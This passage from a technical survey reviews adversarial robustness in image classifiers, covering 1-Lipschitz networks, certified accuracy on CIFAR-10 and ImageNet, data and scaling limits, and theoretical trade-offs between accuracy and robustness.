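| 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
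| 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Quadrupling the parameters raised certified accuracy by two points at the smallest radius and lowered it at the two larger radii. When Hu and colleagues enlarged the network further without extra images, ordinary accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy fell. Adding computer-generated images to the training set of the 256-million-parameter network raised certified accuracy by 6 points at the smallest radius and by more than 11 at the largest.

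Design also matters more than parameter count. Two older 1-Lipschitz networks with 236 million parameters each reached 64.4% and 64.8% at 36/255, well below the 71.2% of the smallest LipNeXt. Prach and Lampert also found that 1-Lipschitz networks can fit the CIFAR-10 training images robustly. Together, these results are strong evidence that size is not the main limit on this dataset.

The benefit of size grows on harder datasets. Without generated images, going from 64 to 256 million parameters changed certified accuracy by the following number of percentage points:

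| Dataset | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +2.0 | −0.4 | −2.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | +2.8 | +1.4 | +0.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | +3.0 | +4.1 | +2.8 |

On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the radii 36/255 and 1:

| Network | Parameters | Generated training images | Accuracy / certified, radius 36/255 | Accuracy / certified, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
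| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% / 37.6% | not reported |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% / 40.7% | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

In a cleaner test of size, Hu and colleagues varied only the width of a 32-layer LipNeXt on a subset of 400 ImageNet classes. As the network grew from about 64 million to 1 billion parameters, certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%. Each doubling added between 1.6 and 2.0 points, with no sign of levelling off. Doubling the parameters by adding depth instead, from 64 to 128 layers at a fixed width, left certified accuracy almost unchanged (26.9% and 26.8%).

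Size therefore seems to limit the accuracy of 1-Lipschitz networks on ImageNet, at least up to a billion parameters. This fits the larger estimates from the law of robustness, but it is weak evidence for the law, because ordinary networks also tend to improve with size. The accuracies were also measured on new images, where a larger network can do better even if a smaller one could already fit the training set.

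Network size is also not the only limit on certified accuracy on ImageNet. BRONet, trained with extra generated images, reached 40.7% at a radius of 36/255, slightly more than a LipNeXt with twelve times as many parameters trained without extra images.

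## Why robust accuracy fails to carry over to new images

In 2020, Yang and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 that labelled 99.84% of the training images and 83.51% of the test images correctly. Under attack at the usual ℓ∞ radius, its accuracy was 93.45% on the training images but only 43.51% on the test images. If the classes are as far apart in the distribution as in the dataset, some classifier has no such drop, but the separation argument doesn't provide a way to find it from 50,000 examples.

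### The gap on four datasets

The generalisation gap under attack varies greatly between datasets. These are the results of adversarial training, with the separation ratios from the distance measurements alongside:

| Dataset | Minimum separation relative to 2ε | Accuracy under attack, training images | Accuracy under attack, test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (larger network) | 3.7 | 99.95% | 98.03% | 1.9 |
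| CIFAR-10 | 3.4 | 93.45% | 43.51% | 49.9 |
| SVHN | 1.5 | 79.91% | 54.17% | 25.7 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 18 | 90.48% | 82.25% | 8.2 |

The distance between classes does not predict the gap. Relative to ε, CIFAR-10 is almost as well separated as MNIST and much better separated than SVHN, but its gap is by far the largest.

Smoothness does not close the gap between training and test accuracy either. Among the neural networks that Yang and colleagues tested, the smoothest had the largest gaps, although they note that for linear classifiers, a smaller Lipschitz constant means a larger margin and better results on new data.

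They then tried dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step. They switched off 20% for CIFAR-10 and 50% for SVHN.

| Dataset | Method | Dropout | Under attack, training images | Under attack, test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | no | 93.5% | 43.5% | 49.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | yes | 87.1% | 43.1% | 44.1 |
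| CIFAR-10 | TRADES (β = 6) | no | 91.2% | 48.6% | 42.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES (β = 6) | yes | 78.8% | 52.3% | 26.5 |
| SVHN | TRADES (β = 6) | no | 82.0% | 58.1% | 23.9 |
| SVHN | TRADES (β = 6) | yes | 69.2% | 63.2% | 6.0 |

Dropout narrowed every gap between training and test accuracy, but mostly by lowering accuracy on the training images. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, the gap shrank by 16 points, but test accuracy rose by only 4. With plain adversarial training, test accuracy did not improve.

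Longer training can reduce robustness on new images, an effect called robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows it for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy on the test images jumped when the learning rate first dropped, at epoch 100, then declined as training continued. According to Yang and colleagues, Rice and colleagues tried several remedies and found that only stopping early helped, and only partly.

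### The best results by 2026

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen a lot since then. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack, lists an adversarially trained network from 2018 at 44.04% for ℓ∞ radius 8/255. In April 2026 its top entry was still the 2024 network of Bartoldson and colleagues, with 73.71%, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) gives the same ranking. A modified version of the 2024 network scored 75.28% against AutoAttack but 73.10% against stronger attacks.

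The highest published robust accuracy seems to be 74.97%, from a vision transformer that is not on the leaderboard. Wu, Song and colleagues reported it in 2025 in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, along with an ordinary accuracy of 95.76%.

Most robust networks still have lower ordinary accuracy as well. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks from the leaderboard with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The robust networks' ordinary accuracy averaged 87.5%, about 7.6 points lower.

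### A robust classifier that cannot be learned from the data

Prach and Lampert proved that a problem can have a perfect robust classifier and an easily learned accurate one, and still defeat every attempt to learn a robust one. For any number n of training examples, they construct a family of two-class problems with these properties:

- Every problem in the family has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy.
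- One simple learning algorithm reaches 100% ordinary accuracy on all of them.
- With n training examples, every learning algorithm has a robust accuracy below 51% on average over the family.

Each input consists of d = ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7 numbers. The first d − 1 are each +1 or −1 at random, so they form a corner of a hypercube. A rule φ labels every corner + or −, and each problem in the family has its own rule. The last number is a small value δ for inputs labelled + and −δ for inputs labelled −.

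An ordinary classifier needs only the sign of the last number. A robust classifier can ignore that number, round each of the others to +1 or −1, and look up the corner's label in φ. Perturbations shorter than 1 can't change the rounding. Inputs with different labels are at different corners, so the classes are at least 2 apart, however small δ is. The distance-based construction would therefore give a 1-Lipschitz classifier with a certified radius of at least 1 at every possible input.

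A learner doesn't know φ, and this limits its robust accuracy:

1. An adversary with radius δ can set the last number to zero. The learner's classifier must then find the label from the corner alone.
2. There are 2^(d−1) corners, and n training examples show the labels of at most n of them. A new input therefore falls on a corner the learner has seen with probability at most n/2^(d−1).
3. Averaged over all possible rules, the label of an unseen corner is a fair coin flip that has nothing to do with the labels of the other corners. Any guess is wrong half the time.
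4. The average error under attack is therefore at least ½(1 − n/2^(d−1)) = ½ − n/2^d. Since 2^d is at least 128n, this is at least 49.2%.

For a training set the size of CIFAR-10 (n = 50,000), the construction needs only 23 dimensions. The training set covers at most 1.2% of the hypercube's roughly 4.2 million corners, so no learner can average more than 50.6% robust accuracy.

This construction resembles the grid that Li and colleagues used to show that a robust network may need exponential size. Here a larger network would not help, because the training data lacks the necessary labels. Overlapping classes, which explain the example by Tsipras and colleagues, are not the cause either.

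However, the bound is an average over all rules, and for any particular rule, a learner that assumes it from the start does well. The labels of photographs are not arbitrary, so a learning method with the right built-in assumptions could need far fewer examples. The theorem doesn't establish how close current networks come to having those assumptions.

### How many images would be enough

Prach and Lampert also proved an upper bound. Suppose the pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and some classifier has 100% robust accuracy at ℓ∞ radius δ. Then

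n = 37 · ⌈1/δ⌉^d

training images are enough for the nearest-neighbour rule to reach an average robust accuracy of 99% at radius δ/2. (The brackets mean rounding up.)

The proof divides the space of images into ⌈1/δ⌉^d boxes with sides of length δ. If a test image shares its box with a training image, the two are at most δ apart and must have the same label, because images with different labels are at least 2δ apart. If the test image is then perturbed by δ/2, that training image is still within 1.5δ of it, and every image of another class is at least 1.5δ away. The nearest neighbour therefore still has the right label, apart from exact ties.

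The remaining risk is that a test image falls in a box without any training image. For a box with probability p, the chance that the test image lands there and all n training images miss it is p(1 − p)^n, which is at most 1/(en). Summed over all boxes, the chance is at most ⌈1/δ⌉^d/(en). With the stated n, this bound equals 1/(37e), just under 1%.

For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072 and half the minimum separation is about 0.1, so the bound is 37 · 10^3072 images. The usual smaller radius of 8/255 would allow boxes with sides of about 0.149, but the bound would still be around 10^2598 images. The actual training set has 50,000. Separation alone thus guarantees that enough data would solve the problem, but the amount guaranteed to suffice is impossibly large. The hypercube example shows that exponential growth with d is sometimes unavoidable.

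Real photographs fill only a small part of the space, so fewer images than this should be enough. Prach and Lampert measured how the ℓ2 distance from a CIFAR-10 test image to its nearest training image shrinks as the training set grows. The distance shrank at about the rate expected for data with 28 dimensions instead of 3,072. By extrapolation, bringing the nearest neighbour to a distance of about 1 would take at least 10^31 images.

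A distance of 1 is stricter than necessary for the usual ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Dai and colleagues calculate that CIFAR-10 images with different labels are about 4 or more apart. If that held for all new images, a nearest neighbour of the right class within 3.7 would be close enough. On the same scaling, this would take roughly 10^15 images. That still makes the nearest-neighbour rule impractical, but not necessarily a network, which can learn more from each image than its position.

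### The Gaussian example of 2018

The first proof that robustness can require more data showed a much smaller difference. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes with spherical Gaussian noise around opposite means. Each mean has length √d, and the noise in each feature has a standard deviation of at most a constant times d^(1/4). A single training example is enough for 99% ordinary accuracy. For 99% robust accuracy in ℓ∞, on the order of ε²√d examples are enough, and every learning algorithm needs at least about ε²√d/log d.

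For example, let each of 10,000 features have mean +1 or −1, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 5. The learner multiplies each training example by its label, averages the results, and uses the average as the weights of a linear classifier:

- With one example, the weights are mostly noise. On an ordinary new input the noise largely cancels out, so the score on the correct side averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550. Accuracy is above 99.9%.
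- An adversary with ε = 0.5 can push every feature against its weight, and the noise then adds up instead of cancelling. The score falls by about 20,300, and almost every input gets the wrong label.
- With ten examples, the noise in the weights is about a third as large. The adversary can lower the score by only about 7,500, and robust accuracy is above 99%.

The number of examples needed grows with √d here, and exponentially with d for the hypercube. The Gaussian classes also overlap slightly, so this case doesn't show what happens when classes are separated. For separated classes, Prach and Lampert cite a result by Bhattacharjee and colleagues that learning a robust linear classifier with the largest possible margin can take d times as many examples.

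In Schmidt and colleagues' other model, every feature is +1 or −1, much like the black and white pixels of MNIST. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 removes the perturbation, so it needs no more examples than ordinary learning does. Adding this rounding step to networks on MNIST greatly reduced the number of training images they needed. This may be why the gap is so small on MNIST.

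### Certified accuracy and the number of training images

To find out whether data are scarce in practice, Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10. They used proportionally more epochs for smaller subsets, so every network had the same amount of computation. Each doubling of the training set raised certified robust accuracy at radius 36/255 by about 5 percentage points, reaching 62% on the full set.

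If each doubling of the training set kept adding the same number of points, gaining the remaining 38 points of certified accuracy would take seven or eight more doublings, or about 10 million images. But the gain per doubling cannot stay constant. On MNIST, where certified accuracy is much higher, the curve flattens near the top. On CIFAR-100, it is almost flat at the bottom, where there are too few images to do better than guessing.

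More computation without more images helped much less, and its benefit shrank as training got longer. The type of network also mattered surprisingly little. After long training, a convolutional network and an MLP had very similar certified accuracy, although convolution helps greatly in ordinary image classification. Convolution builds in assumptions about images, such as that an object looks the same wherever it appears, but these do not seem to be what robust learning lacks.

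Prach and Lampert suggest a reason why accuracy might rise with the logarithm of the number of training images. If the prediction for a test image depends only on the few training images most similar to it, the nth training image has a chance proportional to 1/n of being one of them. The sum of these chances grows like the logarithm of the number of training images.

### Faint directions that predict the label

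The hypercube has one feature that predicts the label perfectly but is too small to survive an attack. Prach and Lampert looked for something similar in CIFAR-10 by splitting the images into principal components, as in their experiments on fitting the training set. They kept only some of the components, and trained an ordinary network and a 1-Lipschitz network on what was left. These are the results on test images:

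| Components kept | Share of variance | Accuracy, ordinary network | Certified robust accuracy, 1-Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 | 100% | 94% | 62% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |

An ordinary network can reach 85% accuracy using only directions that account for 2% of the variance. Even the last 1,024 components, with 0.02% of the variance, gave 39% accuracy, about four times the accuracy of random guessing.

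The last row is the closest to the hypercube. It combines the 16 strongest directions, which are of little use for predicting the label of a new image, with thousands of faint ones that are very useful. Adding the faint directions to the strong ones doubled the ordinary network's accuracy, from 43% to 86%, but raised certified robust accuracy by only 4 percentage points.

This explains why robust classification is harder on CIFAR-10, since ordinary networks can use information that robust ones cannot. It is weaker evidence that more data would close the gap. In the hypercube, the strong features completely determine the label, so the learner only needs to see more corners. In the last row, components 17 to 512 are missing, and there may be no robust classifier that does well without them, however much data it is trained on.

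The same 1-Lipschitz architecture reached 93.2% accuracy with one loss and 61.7% certified robust accuracy with another, so the architecture does not explain the failure. No intermediate setting of the loss did well on both.

### Generated training images

Since nobody can go back and collect more of CIFAR-10, researchers generate extra images with diffusion models, which learn to produce new images by removing noise step by step. RobustBench lists several networks with the same architecture, WideResNet-70-16, that differ in how many generated images they used:

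| Generated images | Year | Accuracy | Robust accuracy at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2022 | 85.66% | 57.61% |
| 1 million | 2021 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Training on 50 million images from a newer generator worked better than training on 100 million from an older one, which suggests that image quality matters as well as quantity. The training methods also differ, so this is not a controlled comparison.

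In a controlled test, Wu, Song and colleagues trained the same vision transformer on different mixtures of real CIFAR-10 images and images from a pool of 50 million generated ones. With real images only, robust accuracy was 56.85% and ordinary accuracy was 77.16%. With 90% generated images, they were 73.77% and 94.40%. Both rose by about 17 points, so at least that much of the loss of ordinary accuracy was not necessary for robustness. Without any real images, the results were almost the same (73.56% and 94.41%).

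Generated images also help certified networks, but less than the subset experiments would suggest. Hu and colleagues report that they raised the certified accuracy of BRONet from 70.6% to 78.3% at radius 36/255. Prach and Lampert say that a similar record of 78.1% relied on a million generated images. Adding a million images doubles the training set more than four times, which at 5 points per doubling would have added over 20 points. In Prach and Lampert's own tests, the benefit of generated images for 1-Lipschitz networks also shrank unless the networks grew. The generated images may be imperfect, or the networks may already have reached the point where more data helps less.

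### Scaling laws for robust accuracy

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how much further this approach can go. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images from seven generators of different quality. They then fitted the loss under attack on test images with the formula

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. The constant E is the loss that remains however large both become. A worse generator raises B and E, so more of its images help less and the final result is poorer.

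With good generators, the best use of extra computation was to enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate. By this standard, the previous record holder was too large and was trained on too few images. A network with less than a third as many parameters, trained on more images, reached about one point higher robust accuracy with the same amount of training computation.

The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Reaching human performance, also about 90% in their small study, would take around 10^30 arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times the computation used for their best network. At that scale, 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024 would need 3,000 years. Some of the remaining 10% error probably comes from attacks that change what people see in an image.

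The forecast extends far beyond the data and covers only one type of network and one training method. The separation of the test images still guarantees that some function scores 100% on them. So far, though, progress has been as slow as predicted. The best published result rose by little more than a percentage point between 2024 and 2026. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that robust accuracy grows much more slowly with computation than ordinary accuracy, and that adding generated images gives more robust accuracy for the same computation.

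### Too little data, hard computation or poor training

Prach and Lampert conclude that the amount of training data is the main factor in robust performance. Their subset experiments support this well, at least for certified accuracy with current methods. But more data does not always help. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof by Chen and colleagues that, for some distributions, more training data can widen the gap between a robust model and an ordinary one.

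The success of generated images also complicates the explanation. The recipe behind most of the recent records uses a diffusion model that learned only from CIFAR-10 itself. Its images cannot contain any information about the distribution that was not already in the 50,000 photographs or in the design of the generator. If they raise robust accuracy by 17 points, adversarial training on the photographs alone was leaving a lot of information unused. (This doesn't apply to every result. The certified record of 78.1% used a filter trained on 940 million other images.)

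In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) trained classifiers on generated images and also pushed their internal features to resemble those that a diffusion model computes while removing noise. This consistently improved both ordinary and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, the features came from the same diffusion model as the images, so training on even 50 million of its images had not given the classifier everything useful that the diffusion model had learned.

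Computational hardness is a separate obstacle, because the data may determine a robust classifier that no practical algorithm can find. Yang and colleagues cite an example by Bubeck and colleagues in which finding a robust and accurate classifier takes far more computation than finding one that is only accurate.

The hypercube shows how this can happen. Suppose a cipher with a secret 128-bit key generates the rule φ. Each training example rules out about half of the remaining keys, so with unlimited computing power, 150 examples would almost certainly identify the right one. The robust classifier is also small and fast for anyone who has the key. But if the cipher is secure, no efficient algorithm can predict the labels of unseen corners better than chance, however many examples it can practically collect.

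Nobody has shown that photographs are like this. People's robust vision shows that a robust classifier can run efficiently, but not that one can be learned efficiently from labelled images. However, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen steadily with better generators and longer training, which probably wouldn't happen if the problem were as hard as breaking a cipher.

Poor optimisation, meaning here a failure to minimise the training loss, is the least convincing of the three explanations for CIFAR-10. Networks with and without Lipschitz constraints can fit its training images robustly, and in robust overfitting, test results can get worse while the training loss is still falling. Many networks fit those images robustly, but training tends to find one that does badly on new images. Early stopping, generated images and borrowed features all lead training to a better one without new photographs.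 The shortage of data is therefore real, but its extent depends on the training method, and nobody knows how much robust accuracy the existing 50,000 images could support.

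## Trade-offs that remain when classes are separated

More data would help a learner find the classifier that separation guarantees, but robust accuracy is guaranteed only for perturbation radii up to r, half the distance between the closest images of different classes. Beyond r, even the best possible classifier makes errors under attack. Robustness measured by the average certificate can also conflict with accuracy, however far apart the classes are.

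### Radii larger than r

Suppose that each image is a single number. Class − has one image at 0, which makes up 60% of the data. Class + has an image at 2 (10% of the data) and another at 10 (30%). The closest pair is 2 apart, so r = 1. The best possible results at each radius are:

| Perturbation radius ε | Highest robust accuracy | Highest ordinary accuracy at that robust accuracy | Highest robust accuracy with every label correct |
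|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 to 2 | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| 2 to 5 | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| 5 to 10 | 60% | 90% | 30% |
| above 10 | 60% | 60% | 0% |

At ε = 1.5, an adversary can move the images at 0 and 2 to the same point, so a classifier can protect only one of them. A boundary at 1.6 protects the image at 0 and still labels the image at 2 correctly. At ε = 3, an adversary can move either image onto the other, so a classifier that protects one must mislabel the other, and a classifier that labels both correctly protects neither.

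The same pattern holds for any separated dataset. When the perturbation radius ε is between r and 2r, a classifier cannot be robust on every image, but it can still label every image correctly because no image lies within ε of an image from another class. Robustness can reduce ordinary accuracy only when ε exceeds 2r. For the CIFAR-10 training images in ℓ∞, r is about 27/255 and 2r about 54/255, so the usual radius of 8/255 is well below both.

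Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, describe an extreme case in which two equally common images from different classes are less than ε apart. Labelling both correctly gives 100% ordinary accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Giving every input the same label gives 50% on both measures, and no classifier has higher robust accuracy.

They also warn that if the radius is even slightly too large, the most robust classifier can disagree with the most accurate one on half of all inputs. With two images that have different labels, once ε exceeds half the distance between them, a constant classifier is as robust as any other, but it mislabels one of the images. While ε is less than the full distance, however, a classifier with its boundary close to one of the images is equally robust and labels both correctly.

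### One radius for every image

Because r depends only on the closest pair, a single radius for the whole dataset is smaller than most images allow. Chowdhury and Urner illustrate this with four points in the plane. On the left, two points from different classes are at heights 0.9 and 1.1. On the right, far from the first pair, two more are at heights 0.9 and 2. The left pair limits the common radius to 0.1, although the right pair could have a radius of 0.55.

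A horizontal boundary at height 1 has 100% robust accuracy at radius 0.1, but it passes within 0.1 of the lower point on the right. A boundary that bends upwards on the right gives both points there a radius of 0.55, but its robust accuracy at radius 0.1 is no higher.

In CIFAR-10, the average training image could have an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.24, more than twice the 0.106 that the closest pair allows.

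### The largest average certificate

Béthune and colleagues describe two extremes among 1-Lipschitz classifiers. One is the signed distance function to the most accurate classifier's boundary, which has the largest worst-case certificate among classifiers with the lowest possible error. The other maximizes the average certificate, counting certificates on misclassified images as negative. This average is the mean of y·f(x), where y is +1 or −1 depending on the class.

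The negative sign for misclassified inputs matters. Massena and colleagues give these inputs a radius of zero, the natural choice for a robustness certificate. But maximising the average certificate under that convention would favour a classifier that gives every image the same huge score, because half the images would have an enormous radius and the rest would count as zero.

When the two classes are equally common, twice the largest signed average equals the Wasserstein-1 distance between them, which is the smallest average distance the images of one class must be moved to turn that class into the other. The function that attains the maximum is also what the discriminator is trained to approximate in a Wasserstein GAN, an image generator that learns by comparing its output with real images.

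This function can be a very poor classifier even when the classes don't overlap. Béthune and colleagues prove it with n pairs of points on a line. With the class labels arranged so that the score rises from left to right, class − has points at 0, 4, 8 and so on, and class + has points at 3, 7, 11 and so on. For 20 pairs, the first six points have these scores:

| Position | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 11 |
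|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | − | + | − | + | − | + |
| Signed distance function | −1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| A function with the largest average certificate | −2.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

1. The cheapest way to turn class − into class + moves every point 3 to the right.
2. To attain the maximum, the score must therefore rise by the full 3 from each negative point to its positive partner.
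3. The next pair starts only 1 further on, so the score can fall by at most 1 in between. It climbs by at least 2 per pair.
4. Wherever the score changes sign, nearly all the negative points to the right and nearly all the positive points to the left get the wrong label.

At most n + 2 of the 2n points get the right label, or 55% for 20 pairs. (Béthune and colleagues count n + 1, or 52.5%, but a function that decreases between the pairs can classify one more point correctly.) Accuracy approaches 50% as n grows, although the classes stay 1 apart.

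For 20 pairs, the average signed certificate is 1.5, compared with 0.55 for the signed distance function. The gain comes from large certificates that outweigh large errors. In the last pair, the positive point has a certificate of 38.5 and the misclassified negative point counts as −35.5, so the pair adds 3 to the total. At any radius below 0.5, the signed distance function has 100% robust accuracy and the other function has at most 55%. A large average certificate is therefore a poor guide to robust accuracy at a chosen radius.

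### Moving between the extremes

Several losses have a setting that moves a network from one extreme towards the other. Writing s for the signed certificate y·f(x), Béthune and colleagues consider these:

- The hinge loss is max(0, m − s), so an image adds nothing once s reaches the margin m. If m is at most r, the distance-based classifier has zero loss. If m is larger than any score the network can reach, every image adds m − s, and minimising the loss maximises the average certificate.
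- A combined loss is −s + α·max(0, m − s). At α = 0 only the average certificate counts, and a very large α gives the behaviour of the hinge loss.
- Cross-entropy with temperature τ is log(1 + exp(−τs)). For small τ this is close to log 2 − τs/2, so minimising it again maximises the average certificate. For large τ, the wrongly labelled images dominate.

For example, at τ = 1, a misclassified image with s = −0.1 has only 1.1 times as much influence on the gradient as a correctly classified one with s = 0.1. At τ = 100, it has about 22,000 times as much.

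Béthune and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 many times, with different settings of each loss. Plotting accuracy against certified robust accuracy at ℓ2 radius 36/255 gave a Pareto front, a curve along which neither measure improves without a loss in the other. They give exact figures for a related experiment, which used cross-entropy, a different network and no data augmentation:

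| Temperature τ | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Under attack at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.8% | 30.8% | 10.0% | 2.0% | 52.5% |
| 4 | 62.1% | 42.9% | 25.5% | 13.1% | 56.8% |
| 2 | 56.8% | 44.6% | 33.0% | 23.1% | 53.5% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 43.3% | 36.2% | 29.3% | 48.2% |
| 0.5 | 45.0% | 39.8% | 34.8% | 30.4% | 43.4% |
| 0.25 | 40.6% | 37.0% | 33.5% | 29.7% | 39.5% |

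The best temperature for certified accuracy falls from 2 to 1 to 0.5 as the radius grows. A temperature of 0.25 gives worse results than 0.5 in every column, so moving further towards the largest average certificate no longer helps at these radii.

Some of the apparent trade-off comes from loose certificates. At τ = 8, accuracy under attack is 22 points above certified accuracy, while at τ = 0.25 the difference is less than 3 points. Accuracy under attack at 36/255 is highest with τ = 4, which lowers ordinary accuracy by less than one point. However, a stronger attack might find more errors.

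The front also depends on the network. On Fashion-MNIST, larger networks improved both accuracy and the average signed certificate. The temperature largely determined a network's position on the front. When one network began training at τ = 1 and another at τ = 4, and both finished at τ = 2, they predicted the same class for 93.5% of the validation images.

On training images, the right loss can nearly remove the conflict between accuracy and certified robustness. When Béthune and colleagues fitted random CIFAR-100 labels using cross-entropy with τ = 256, accuracy was 99.9% and certified robust accuracy at 36/255 was 38.2%. With the combined loss (α = 256, m = 36/255), accuracy was 99.8% and certified robust accuracy was 91%.

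### Which trade-offs separation rules out

Researchers use "trade-off" for a conflict between accuracy and robustness in the best possible classifiers, in a limited class of classifiers, or in trained networks. Separation rules out this conflict only for the best possible classifiers, and only at radii below 2r.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) notes that a classifier's error under attack (robust error) is never smaller than its error without one (natural error), and that the two are equal at ε = 0. A gap between them does not by itself imply a trade-off, because one classifier may still minimize both. In Tsipras and colleagues' example with overlapping classes, no classifier minimizes both.

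Chowdhury and Urner prove that the lowest natural error equals the lowest robust error exactly when some classifier with the lowest natural error has no probability mass within ε of its decision boundary. Separated classes meet this condition for ε below r. Chowdhury and Urner also cover classes that are only nearly separated. If the most accurate classifier's boundary lies halfway between the classes and a share q of inputs lies within ε of it, its robust error is at most q above the lowest possible. The most robust classifier's natural error is likewise at most q above the lowest possible, so a few close pairs can cause only a small trade-off.

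Restricting the type of classifier can bring back the trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy. Suppose four equally common images lie in a plane, with class − at (−2, 0) and (2, 0) and class + at (0, 0.2) and (0, 4). The classes are about 2 apart, so the distance-based classifier protects all four images at ε = 0.5. A straight boundary that labels all four correctly must pass within 0.5 of three of them, so it protects only the image at (0, 4). A horizontal line at height 2 mislabels (0, 0.2) but protects the other three. A straight boundary can therefore achieve either 100% ordinary and 25% robust accuracy, or 75% of both. The same trade-off could arise for a neural network that is too small for its task.

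We also can't infer from separation which classifier a network will learn from limited data. Most measured trade-offs, including the CIFAR-10 front, come from comparing trained networks.

Yang and colleagues call the trade-off "not intrinsic", meaning that a classifier with both high accuracy and high robustness exists for a fixed ε well below r. In Béthune and colleagues' more qualified view, robustness can rise only up to a point at a given training accuracy, and accepting lower training accuracy lets it rise further. They add that generalisation complicates this trade-off.

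The two views are compatible, because Yang and colleagues fix the radius in advance, while Béthune and colleagues count larger certificates as a further gain. The conflict between Béthune and colleagues' two extremes does not make the trade-off in their CIFAR-10 front at 36/255 unavoidable. By Dai and colleagues' calculations, that radius is far below r, so some 1-Lipschitz function scores practically 100% on both measures for the images in the dataset. The front shows what a particular network learned from 50,000 images with a particular loss.

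### Redefining robustness

Some researchers have tried to remove the conflict by changing what a classifier has to achieve. Chowdhury and Urner propose a radius that adapts to each input, so that a classifier should keep its label constant around an image as far as the most accurate classifier does. The most accurate classifier then meets the robustness requirement by definition.

Its boundary is unknown, so nobody can compute this measure directly from data. As a substitute, Chowdhury and Urner give each image a radius of c times its distance to the nearest image with a different label. If c is at most ½, the balls around images with different labels never overlap. In the example on the number line, c = ½ gives the images at 0, 2 and 10 radii of 1, 1 and 5.

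Chowdhury and Urner train a nearest-neighbour classifier after replacing each image with random points from the ball around it. They prove that the classifier's ordinary accuracy still approaches 100% when every input has a single correct label. The number of images that the proof requires grows faster than exponentially with the number of pixel values, and their 2021 experiments used only synthetic data. The later version of the work, *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2022), presents the proof as support for the claim in its title.

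Adaptive radii don't guarantee protection against an adversary with a fixed budget. In the number-line example, an adversary with a budget of 1.5 can still change the classifier's label for at least one of the images at 0 and 2, even if the classifier meets the adaptive standard. The radii can also be too large. In CIFAR-10 the average ℓ∞ radius would be about 61/255, but according to work that Tramèr and colleagues cite, noise of 25/255 is enough to fool people reliably. The standard would then require the classifier to keep an image's original label even when people can no longer see what the image shows.

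*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) keeps the perturbation radius but changes the training target. The usual objective compares a network's probabilities at a perturbed input x′ with the true probabilities at the original input x. If the true probability of "cat" is 0.7 at x and 0.9 at x′, this objective penalises a network for correctly giving 0.9 at x′. The paper's "self-consistent robust error" compares the network's probabilities at x′ with the true probabilities at x′, so a network that gives the true probabilities everywhere has zero error.

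In practice those probabilities are unknown. Pang and colleagues prove that if the objective measures differences with a true distance, the new error differs from the usual one by at most C. Here C is the largest change in the true probabilities within ε of an input, averaged over inputs. They therefore train on the usual objective but replace the KL divergence with squared error. Once the usual error falls below C, reducing it further can make the new error rise, which they suggest as an explanation for robust overfitting.

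On CIFAR-10 with a million generated images, the method of Pang and colleagues raised ordinary accuracy from 86.0% to 88.1% and robust accuracy at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 from 60.7% to 61.5%. Some other training settings also differed from the earlier network's. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a trade-off remains when training data are limited.

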